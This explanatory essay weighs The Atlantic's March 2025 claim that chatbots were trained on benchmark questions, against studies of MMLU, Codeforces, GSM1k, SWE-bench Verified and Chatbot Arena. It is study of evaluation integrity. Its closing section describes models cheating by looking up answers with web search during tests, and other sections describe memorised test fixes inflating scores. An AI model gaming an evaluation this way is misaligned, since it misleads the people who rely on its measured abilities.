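# The Atlantic's "Chatbots Are Cheating on Their Benchmark Tests" and the evidence on data contamination

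## What the Atlantic article claimed in March 2025

In *Chatbots Are Cheating on Their Benchmark Tests*, published in The Atlantic in the first week of March 2025, Alex Reisner argued that the best-known AI chatbots had been trained on the questions later used to test them. He drew on research into this problem, which specialists call data contamination, and argued that it made the rising scores the chatbots' makers advertised poor evidence of improvement. He also suggested that AI progress was slowing and might be near its end.

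### Benchmarks and why companies quote them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers and companies use to score and compare AI models. The model responds to the questions, a program usually marks the answers, and the result is a single number, such as the percentage correct. Benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, points out that a company can run them repeatedly while developing a model to track its progress.

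Reisner's main example was Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the team estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. That left a lot of room for improvement, and a company could show that its new model was an advance by quoting a higher score.

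Benchmark scores also help sell models. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) described technology firms as eager to show how their models compared with rivals and with their own earlier versions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note that scores influence which models people adopt, what gets researched and how people talk about AI progress. Of the eleven commercial releases they list between April 2025 and March 2026, eight reported a score on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, so the practice Reisner criticized continued for at least a year after his article. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, also became "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases" after its publication in August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

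People already know the answers to the 15,908 questions in MMLU. They use the test because they hope that a model that gets, say, 80% of the questions right would do about as well on others of the same sort. Correctly answering questions that were not in the model's training data is called generalization. Reisner compared it to a student learning how to multiply any two numbers, rather than only that 2 x 3 = 6.

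A test of generalization therefore needs questions that are new to the model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* defines a test dataset as "a separate dataset, distinct from the training data". In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) illustrate why this matters with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom reasoned through every question while the other had the answer key. An examiner who has only the marks cannot tell the two apart. Evaluators of AI models usually cannot inspect the training data either.

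### How test questions get into training data

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can easily happen by accident. Language models train on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the web by automatic programs. Researchers publish their benchmarks on the web for others to use, so these programs copy the benchmarks too, often with the answers attached. A developer could also add the questions on purpose. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI measurement, allows for both possibilities.

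MMLU was exposed to contamination from the start because students collected its questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Publishing the benchmark added another copy to the web, but companies could still have scraped the practice exams if Hendrycks and colleagues had kept their own file secret.

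Other private tests have the same weakness. Angulo and colleagues describe one in clinical genomics whose writers worked from published case reports. The test never leaks, but the reports are on the web, and a model can answer correctly by retrieving an association it learned from them. Filters that look for matching strings of words will also miss test questions that someone has paraphrased. But not all relevant training data should count as contamination. MMLU's makers wanted to measure knowledge that models pick up from reading, so training a model on anatomy textbooks is legitimate. The problem arises when a model picks the right option without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

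A model cannot have trained on a question that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. The same question may, however, be in a later model's training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, says that a benchmark that is clean today "may be contaminated by tomorrow's web crawl". GPT-3 already existed when MMLU came out, so the finished benchmark cannot have been in its training data, though some of the practice exams may have been. Models with later cutoffs have had more opportunity to train on both.

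Outsiders mostly have to guess how often contamination happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, states that most developers neither track nor disclose it.

### Reisner's argument

Reisner began with AI companies' advertising. The week before, OpenAI had launched GPT-4.5, which it described as its "largest and best model for chat yet". Google had promoted its newest Gemini that February as "the world's best AI model", and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had presented its R1 model as equal to OpenAI's o1. Reisner called this "a narrative of unprecedented, endless progress". He contrasted it with "growing evidence" of a slowdown and the possibility that the chatbot "may already be near its peak". He thought this mattered politically, because the promise of further advances was drawing in huge amounts of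 land, power and money. Yet he wrote that it was nearly impossible to tell how much the technology was improving, because the tests did not work.

He then disclosed that The Atlantic had formed a corporate partnership with OpenAI in 2024, but said its editorial division operates independently of the business side.

Reisner wrote that over the previous two years, researchers had shown that OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepSeek's models, Meta's Llama, Mistral's models, Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen had all been trained on the text of popular benchmarks. He compared them to a student who steals and memorizes a math test and so convinces the teacher that he has learned long division. The problem was common enough that an industry newsletter had run an item titled *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, yet Reisner complained that companies still cited the tests as their main indicators of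 progress. Of the companies he named, only Google DeepMind commented, saying that it took the problem seriously.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek had all advertised MMLU scores in the year before the article, and Reisner wrote that researchers had shown that models from all five had trained on its questions. For models whose training data are secret, the evidence had to be indirect. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* reported that when a wrong answer was removed from a question, OpenAI's models often supplied its exact text. Another team found that GPT-4 did well on programming-contest problems from before its training cutoff and badly on later ones.

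Could anyone repair the tests? Reisner considered three proposals and found each wanting:

- Evaluators could keep writing new questions from new material. This might keep the answers out of training data, but in his view it "breaks the concept of a benchmark", which is supposed to stay the same so that results are comparable.
- Users could vote, as they do on the website Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. He granted that contamination does not affect such votes but considered them subjective and similarly unstable.
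- One language model could judge another, a process that he called "not entirely reliable".

His objection to new questions applies more to comparing scores across years than to ranking models on the same exam. If ten models take a new exam whose questions were written after all their training cutoffs, contamination won't distort their ranking. Comparing this year's scores with last year's is less reliable, because the two exams may differ in difficulty. Evaluators can address this by giving the new exam to old models, if those models are still available. Reisner did not discuss the obvious fourth proposal, keeping the questions private, which the genomics example shows is a partial remedy at best.

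He was also unimpressed by "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The technology, he wrote, was "largely the same" as at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the models were still "word-prediction algorithms". That fairly describes how they produce text, but it leaves out a relevant result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which one model, s1, did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more computing time for each answer. Its training data stayed the same, so leaked questions alone do not readily explain the improvement, although longer working might conceivably help a model recall something it had half memorized.

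At the end of the article, Reisner wrote that AI companies were running "ostentatiously into the red", had yet to find a way to profit from building their large general-purpose models, and "could use a good story about progress". This gives the companies a motive to exaggerate, but it has no bearing on whether the progress was real, since a company short of money would want to tell that story in either case.

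### Leakage, unreliable gains and a slowdown

Reisner claimed that test questions had leaked into training data, that the leak made the advertised gains unreliable, and that progress was slowing. These claims need different kinds of evidence but are easy to conflate. In *Tech Companies Are Cheating On Tests To "Measure" AI*, a March 7 repost of the article on his blog, Low (2025) ended his own headline with "As Its Progress Slows", as if the same finding showed both cheating and a slowdown.

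The studies in the article are mostly about leakage. When a model can reproduce a wrong answer word for word, the most likely explanation is that it was trained on the question, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was intentional. The Atlantic's use of "cheating" in the headline and its comparison with a thieving student suggest intent, but Reisner wrote in the article that contamination is "not necessarily intentional" and that finding and filtering out benchmarks in so much text is extremely difficult.

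The word "cheating" was also ambiguous in the trade press. Computing's *Leading AI models accused of cheating benchmark tests* reported on documents from Louis Hunt, a former finance chief of the AI company LiquidAI, which indicated that open models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Mistral could output test sets verbatim. Hunt's material fed speculation about deliberate manipulation. Greene's *AI benchmarking scandal* covered similar allegations, which also included OpenAI, and left open whether the cause was intent or large-scale scraping. Verbatim recall looks the same in both cases. Deliberate gaming also need not involve training data. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4, a later model, "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

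Showing that the gains are unreliable requires evidence of how much the leaked questions raised each model's score, not just evidence that they leaked. Suppose an old model would score 60% without leaked questions and its successor 70%. If the leak adds five points to each, the company reports 65% and 75%. Both scores are too high, but the ten-point gain is correct. If the leak adds nothing to the old model and eight points to the new one, the company reports an 18-point gain, nearly double the real one. The programming-contest study comes closer to providing the necessary evidence because it compares the same model's results on older and newer problems, but it does not compare the model with its predecessor.

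There is reason to suspect the worse case, since a given benchmark has usually had more time to enter a newer model's training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues more generally that contamination makes the apparent rate of progress diverge from the actual rate. It also observes that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear verbatim in training data. If so, a capable model would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway, and contamination would inflate its score by less than the number of leaked questions suggests.

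Two weeks before Reisner's article, Fodor (2025), a researcher at the University of Melbourne, had also questioned benchmark scores. In *Line Goes Up?*, he argued that they were a highly unsuitable measure of how well language models generalize. He based his argument on limitations of benchmarking in general as well as faults in particular benchmarks, so it would hold even if no training data were contaminated.

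The article offers much less evidence for the slowdown. Reisner mentioned "growing evidence" but described none of it. The contamination studies he described do not measure the pace of improvement, and it is hard to infer a slowdown from them. An inflated score means that a model is less able than its maker suggests, but models could still be improving rapidly from a lower starting point. If benchmarks are too unreliable to show that models are getting better, they cannot show that improvement has stalled either. Evidence of a slowdown would have to come from uncontaminated tests or from something other than benchmarks.

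One recent result, however, suggested fast progress. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems on which the models then available scored only 2%. A month later, as TIME reported, OpenAI's newly announced o3 scored 25.2%. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath, the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3's release, and only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems. Discounting the o3 result for that reason removes evidence of fast progress but does not provide evidence of slow progress.

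## The studies behind the article, 2023 to early 2025

Much of Reisner's evidence came from 2023 experiments on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Newer models have long since replaced both, but these results are still the basis for judging the article, and some support it much better than others.

OpenAI kept the training data for both models secret, so the researchers looked for signs of contamination in the models' answers.

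### Guessing a hidden wrong answer

One MMLU question asks how rubella causes abnormalities in a foetus. The correct option is that the virus crosses the placenta early in pregnancy and infects the foetus. Suppose an experimenter blanks out one of the three wrong options and asks a model to fill it in. Medical knowledge won't help much, because there are countless wrong explanations the model could write. If it writes the missing option word for word, it has probably seen the question before.

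Deng, Zhao and colleagues devised this test for *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. They first removed questions whose options would be easy to complete, such as those with true-or-false answers or mathematical symbols, and those in which two options shared much of their wording. They then prompted the model to use its "benchmark knowledge" and not to repeat an option already shown.

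Reisner wrote that ChatGPT supplied the exact missing option 57% of the time. The paper's abstract and results table give 57% for GPT-4 and 52% for ChatGPT. But its introduction, discussion and conclusion give 57% for ChatGPT, so the error came from the paper. The five-point difference does not affect Reisner's argument.

The two OpenAI models rarely managed this on other benchmarks. Both scored 0% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and neither got above 12% on any of the other four. This suggests that they weren't just good at inventing plausible wrong answers. When Deng and colleagues deliberately trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test questions, it filled in almost 100% of the hidden options. The method therefore detects a model that has thoroughly learned the test. It is harder to tell how often it would wrongly flag a model that has never seen the test.

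Some wrong options are easy to guess without having seen the test. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the question asks which option is not a nonstate actor threatening the United States, and the right answer is China. ChatGPT correctly filled in "Drug traffickers" as one of the wrong options. Those options have to be nonstate actors that do threaten the United States, and a well-informed person asked to name a few might well come up with terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers. The researchers still found the match striking, because they considered the list of possible wrong options potentially endless. Similarly, anyone who sees spring, summer and autumn can supply winter, and a filter for shared wording would not remove that question. A long option such as "By inducing cytokines and chemokines in the mother" is much better evidence of contamination, because nobody would arrive at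 that wording by chance.

A fairer comparison would use questions that no model could have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a test, using newly generated questions on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed far fewer hidden options on these questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some, and the researchers suspect that patterns in the options made this possible. A few exact matches are therefore weak evidence of contamination, but guesswork is unlikely to explain most of a rate above 50%.

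Reisner wrote that researchers had shown that Meta's models, among others, had trained on MMLU questions. In this experiment, Meta's Llama 2 supplied none of the hidden MMLU options and Mistral's model only 1%, so the evidence against Meta has to come from other work. These low scores don't rule out training on MMLU, because a model that misunderstands the task will fail it whether or not it has memorized the test. Deng and colleagues found that most of the other open models they tried kept giving the correct answer instead of the hidden option, however they phrased the instructions.

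The team also searched The Pile and C4, two public text collections that developers have used to train open models. Reviewers compared 100 benchmark questions with the closest passages and judged 23 to be contaminated. One of the paper's examples uses that term loosely. The benchmark asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the matching web page is an article about the seeds' health benefits that mentions they pass through the digestive tract. The page contains the answer but not the question, so it is not a leak of the benchmark.

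None of this measures how many points the leak added to any model's MMLU score. GPT-4 tended to do slightly better on questions whose hidden option it nearly reproduced, but the correlation was only 0.28 (1 would be perfect). Even that may just mean that easy questions have predictable options. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and found between 1% and 47% of them, depending on the benchmark. Models generally scored significantly higher where there was contamination on two of the six, ARC and HellaSwag, but it made little difference on MMLU, Reisner's main example.

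### The hidden-option test in 2026

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy and Karmakar repeated the test on six later models with 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. The models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 15.6% of the time, about a quarter of the rate Deng's team had recorded for GPT-4. Reddy and Karmakar kept all the sampled questions, including any with easily guessed options, which should have raised the rate. OpenAI may have cleaned its training data since Deng's test, but the prompts and questions also differed, so the drop is hard to interpret.

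The paper's much more alarming headline figure is that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization. Reddy and Karmakar counted a question if the model produced at least half the words of the hidden option, or if it could fill in one word blanked out of the question itself. They compared the second task with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary. A language model can easily beat that baseline, because it learns by predicting words from their context and can often fill such a gap in a sentence it has never seen.

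DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest that something went wrong with the experiment. On 100 ordinary MMLU questions, with nothing hidden, R1 got 29% right, where guessing would get 25%. DeepSeek had presented R1 as equal to OpenAI's o1, but even GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's budget model, got 53%. R1 also never filled in a blanked-out word correctly in 513 attempts, while each of the other five models succeeded at least half the time.

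Reddy and Karmakar took this as evidence of an unusual, "distributed" kind of memorization, but a faulty setup seems more likely. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the marking program compared all of that text with the one expected word, it would never find an exact match, but it would often find half the words of a hidden option somewhere in the text. R1's results fit this pattern, with no exact matches and the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. The other models average 17% for exact matches.

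Other numbers in the paper need similar care. When the pair reworded the 100 questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, average accuracy fell by 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another, because the tables give different accuracy for the original questions. Their estimate that contamination added 5.4 points in science and mathematics comes from multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and then by 0.4, not from measuring the effect.

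### Programming problems from before and after the cutoff

Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests. Anyone can submit solutions after a contest ends, and the site runs them against test cases. Since every problem has a date, researchers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Horace He tried this informally when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. According to *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

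Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, did the same with almost 5,000 problems. The team, from Microsoft and Xiamen University, had GPT-4 write a program for each problem and submitted it to Codeforces. They grouped the problems by the site's difficulty ratings, which reflect how human contestants fared.

| Difficulty rating | Solved, October 2010 to September 2021 | Solved, October 2021 to November 2023 |
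|---|---|---|
| Easy (800–1100) | 81.42% | 11.73% |
| Medium (1200–1600) | 43.72% | 0% |
| Hard (1700–2400) | 11.41% | 0% |

Reisner described this work accurately, and it is the strongest evidence in his article. OpenAI had given September 2021 as GPT-4's training cutoff, and the model's results drop sharply at that date. Even with five tries at each medium-difficulty problem, GPT-4 solved only 3% of the new ones at least once, compared with 69% of the old ones.

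Huang and colleagues found only minor fluctuations for a decade and then a sudden drop. A gradual rise in problem difficulty would instead have produced a gradual decline. Such a rise is possible because Codeforces rates problems by how contestants do, so if contestants improved over the years, a problem rated 1,000 in 2023 might be harder than one rated 1,000 in 2012. Huang and colleagues also tested two open models on easy problems from before and after March 2023. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 32.7% to 9.0% and CodeLlama from 10.3% to 4.5%.

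About 70% of GPT-4's failures came on the first test case, which is nearly always the worked example printed in the problem. The share was higher for recent problems. GPT-4 could write working code, but on unfamiliar problems that code often did something other than what the problem required.

If GPT-4 had memorized solutions, it should have done best on the problems whose solutions people had posted most often. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* by counting how often each Codeforces problem was mentioned on GitHub, where programmers share code. They then estimated how these mentions affected the odds that GPT-4's program would pass a test case, controlling for the problem's difficulty.

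For the 6,738 problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions went with a 4.5% rise in GPT-4's odds of passing. The effect was statistically clear but small, enough to turn a 50% chance of passing into about 51%. It disappeared for the 1,378 later problems. This rules out the most obvious explanation other than contamination, that people write more about easy problems. If that were the only reason, GPT-4 should also have done better on the much-discussed problems from after the cutoff.

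The effect looked larger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The odds rose by 47.8% there, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 60%. However, GPT-4 solved none of the Project Euler puzzles published after the cutoff, so nobody can tell from them whether popularity stopped mattering.

Roberts and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on Codeforces at every level of difficulty, both on problems from before the cutoff and on later ones, which were probably new to both models. Scores on the older problems greatly exaggerated what both models could do, but GPT-4's lead on the later ones counts against a sweeping reading of Reisner's claim that contamination made the advertised gains unreliable.

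### Tests with newly written questions

Another way to check for contamination is to write a new test that resembles the old one and see whether scores fall. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, did this for GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math problems, and called their version GSM1k. A model that has learned grade-school math should do about equally well on both.

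Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 7B scored as much as 10% higher on the old test than on the new one, according to *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, the newsletter item that Reisner cited. The leading models scored nearly the same on both. The headline of Tom's Guide's *AI models are getting better at grade school math* went on to say that the models "may be cheating", a fair suspicion about those four models that doesn't fit the leading ones.

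The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The leading models' steady scores are some evidence that they are, since a harder test should have lowered every model's score. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the best models were already scoring over 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, and slightly harder problems might have lowered the weaker models' scores while barely affecting the strongest. Still, the results suggest that contamination helped some models much more than others, and that the top scores in grade-school math were mostly genuine.

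Difficulty is a bigger problem with *MMLU-CF* (2024), in which a Microsoft team presented a multiple-choice test meant to replace MLLU without the contamination. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-instruct, which stood out among the large models, got 71.6%. The team contrasted their results with a score of 88.0% on the original MMLU and attributed the gap to the "challenging and contamination-free nature" of the new test, which combines two explanations. Harder questions would lower the score even of a model that had never seen the leaked ones, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the 88% came from leaked questions. Reddy and Karmakar note that the order of the models also changed, which a uniformly harder test would not cause, though a test that is harder in some subjects than in others might.

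### What the article left out

The headline *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* came from a Halloween-themed newsletter that presented worries about AI as scary stories. The item's "The fear" section includes the line that the state of the art is an illusion, and its "Horror stories" section gives the GSM8K results. It later says that contamination could be addressed. The evidence was real, but the headline expressed a fear that the item examined, and Reisner's readers could easily have mistaken it for the item's conclusion.

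A more serious omission is that the article leaves out evidence of progress. In February 2025, the month before the article, OpenAI published *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which rated several of its models on Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose contests from after the models' training cutoffs and separately checked that the problems had not appeared in training. GPT-4o earned a rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 1258, and o1 reached 1673, better than 89%.

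The earlier studies mostly lacked this comparison of older and newer models on the same problems, none of which the models had trained on. Codeforces rates people and problems on a single scale, so the results can also be compared with those of Huang's team. GPT-4o's rating of 808 is at the very bottom of the team's easy range, which fits GPT-4's poor record on new problems. The rating for o1 is above the top of their medium range, where GPT-4 had solved no new problems on its first try. Leaked questions cannot explain that improvement. Contest programming is only one skill, and it suits these models unusually well because a computer can check every answer. Even so, Reisner dismissed reasoning models as "largely the same" technology without mentioning any result of this kind.

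An early version of o3, the next model, reached a rating of 2724, better than 99.8% of competitors. In the paper, OpenAI gives its assurance about the cutoff when describing o1 but does not repeat it for o3's Codeforces rating. It does say that the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a six-problem contest, took place after the cutoff of the o3 version it tested. With the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as human contestants, o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

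## How labs and evaluators responded, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind, the only company to answer Reisner, also told him it was constantly looking for new ways to evaluate its models, according to the text Low reposted. Less than a year later, OpenAI published evidence that its own models had been trained on the answers to a leading benchmark.

### Filtering out test questions

Developers usually defend against contamination by searching the training data for benchmark text and removing it before training, a process called decontamination. A simple filter splits each test question into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in the training documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a filter that tolerates small differences. When a run of words matches a benchmark question, the program extends the match in both directions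 until it reaches a certain number of mismatches, so it still detects questions in which a few words have been changed.

"How far does a train go in three hours at 60 miles an hour?" and "A locomotive moves at 60 mph. What distance has it covered after 180 minutes?" share almost no wording, but a model that has learned the answer to one is more likely to get the other right. Researchers call training on such rewordings or close equivalents soft contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's training data include close equivalents of sample questions from major reasoning benchmarks.

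Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a unique marker, in their files so that developers can find and delete any document that contains it. A model that reproduces the marker has probably trained on the benchmark. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that many benchmarks have no canary string, and that anyone who copies the questions can leave it out. They add that the marker doesn't help when a model trains on the original sources of the questions, such as the practice exams behind MMLU.

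Reisner cited Microsoft's Phi-4 as an example of incomplete filtering. A member of the team had boasted of "aggressively" removing benchmarks from its training data, but Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) conceded in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that their methods did not catch everything, "including rephrasing". This weakness matters more for Phi-4 than for most models because text written by other language models, including rewrites of web pages, made up 55% of its training mix. If one of those pages contained a test question, the question could have been reworded.

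Reisner did not mention that the team had also tested Phi-4 on new questions, from the November 2024 rounds of two American school mathematics contests. The contests took place after the team had finished collecting training data, and the team looked at the results only after settling the model's design. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, which is good evidence that its mathematical ability was real.

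Phi-4 did less well on another of the team's checks. It outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o by 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH, a public set of competition problems, but trailed it by 56.2 to 72.4 on PhiBench, a set of questions the team wrote. The two tests cover different skills, so the reversal doesn't measure contamination. But the team had used PhiBench to tune Phi-4, which if anything should have raised its score on that test.

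Abdin and colleagues also trusted GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because its questions were original and did not appear on the web. Even such questions can get into training data, as a case from July 2026 shows. The developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model, had deliberately trained it on paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Benchmark makers often supply practice questions for training, separate from the test questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that outsiders who examined the published dataset soon after release found paraphrased GPQA test questions in it too, some of them machine-translated into German. A filter looking for the English wording would miss the translations. The developers apologized and recalculated their averages without GPQA for every model they had compared.

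Outsiders could catch the mistake only because the training data were public. Zhang and colleagues looked at the flagship models of 30 developers and found that nine developers had published enough information for the public to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four of them had open training data, and the other five, including OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, had published an analysis of the overlap. Google's account of Gemini 1.5 Pro was not detailed enough, and Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and Microsoft had published no analysis for the models studied.

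The count covers models with results from before September 2024, so it describes the situation Reisner criticized, not the response to him. Judging by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, disclosure remained rare. Zhang and colleagues also set a fairly low bar, since they checked whether a developer had published meaningful figures but not whether its method was sound. GPT-4 passed, even though OpenAI had reported no contamination on Codeforces problems and GPT-4 later did badly on new problems of the same kind.

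### OpenAI gives up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's own evidence concerned SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test that had become a regular feature of model launches. Each task gives the model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the problem was fixed. The model writes its own fix, and hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, included many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of its tasks and kept 500 for the Verified version.

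In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some tasks were flawed, a problem separate from contamination. Engineers audited 138 tasks that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests relied on a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

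The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 knew the human-written fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal it, adjusting its approach along the way. A second model judged how much of the fix each reply revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

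All three models recalled exact details of at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task after seeing a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected line of code and its position in the file.

OpenAI picked these examples by hand and did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. The models may have learned the fixes without seeing the benchmark, because the projects' code is public and includes the fixes. This makes little difference to the score, since a model that remembers a fix doesn't have to work it out. The two faults also make each other worse, because when a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model that has seen the fix can pass where a better programmer would fail.

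OpenAI, one of the companies Reisner had accused, concluded that higher scores "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". This is close to his claim that contamination makes reported gains unreliable. But OpenAI gave no figure for how much contamination had raised any model's score. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by lucky guesses. Recall could also have helped on ordinary tasks, where it would be much harder to detect.

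The flawed tasks may also explain why progress appeared to slow, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. About 82 tasks were flawed (59.4% of 138). If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest score anyone could get honestly would be about 84%. The best models would already have been close to that limit, so their scores would have leveled off however quickly they were improving.

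OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. It had questioned models about that test and found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the advice later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, which is a fault in the test rather than a leak. Some broken tasks lower scores because their tests require details that the task leaves out, while others raise scores because their tests accept incomplete fixes.

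The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the working tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests, good guesses and memorized fixes could all have contributed, and the audit does not separate their effects.

### Is Chatbot Arena immune?

Reisner called Chatbot Arena "immune to contamination concerns", though he had other objections to it. Visitors write their own prompts and vote between pairs of unnamed models, and a rating system similar to those used in chess turns the votes into scores. There seems to be nothing to leak, because the site has no fixed list of questions and no answer key.

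But people often ask the same things. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 200,000 conversations and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Developers who run their own models on the site receive the prompts sent to those models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all prompts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), published a month earlier, had already warned that models could overfit to the formats and topics popular with the site's users.

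To see whether training on this material helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. They compared each with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site's users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data did not improve general knowledge as measured by MMLU, on which the two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9% respectively.

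LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the experiment does not show that human voters would have preferred the new model. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results closely match the site's rankings, but a match among ordinary models might not hold for one trained on the site's own prompts. LMArena did not dispute that prompts repeat, so "immune" is too strong a word for the Arena, although most prompts are new each month and it is much less exposed than a published exam like MMLU.

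Most of the dispute was about private testing, which let companies try several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tried 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Every score includes some luck, so the best of 27 will tend to look better than it is.

Singh and most of the other researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the site. They demonstrated the problem by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that can choose between scores exploits that margin. LMArena argued more convincingly that new votes keep coming in after a model's release and gradually cancel out the luck. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also promised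 that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Looking up answers during the test

Newer benchmarks often let models run programs and search the web, so a model can cheat by finding the answers during the test, even if it never saw them in training. Answer lookup is easier to deal with than contamination. Evaluators can read the log of what the model did, block the page it used and run the test again, but they can't easily make a model forget answers it has memorized.

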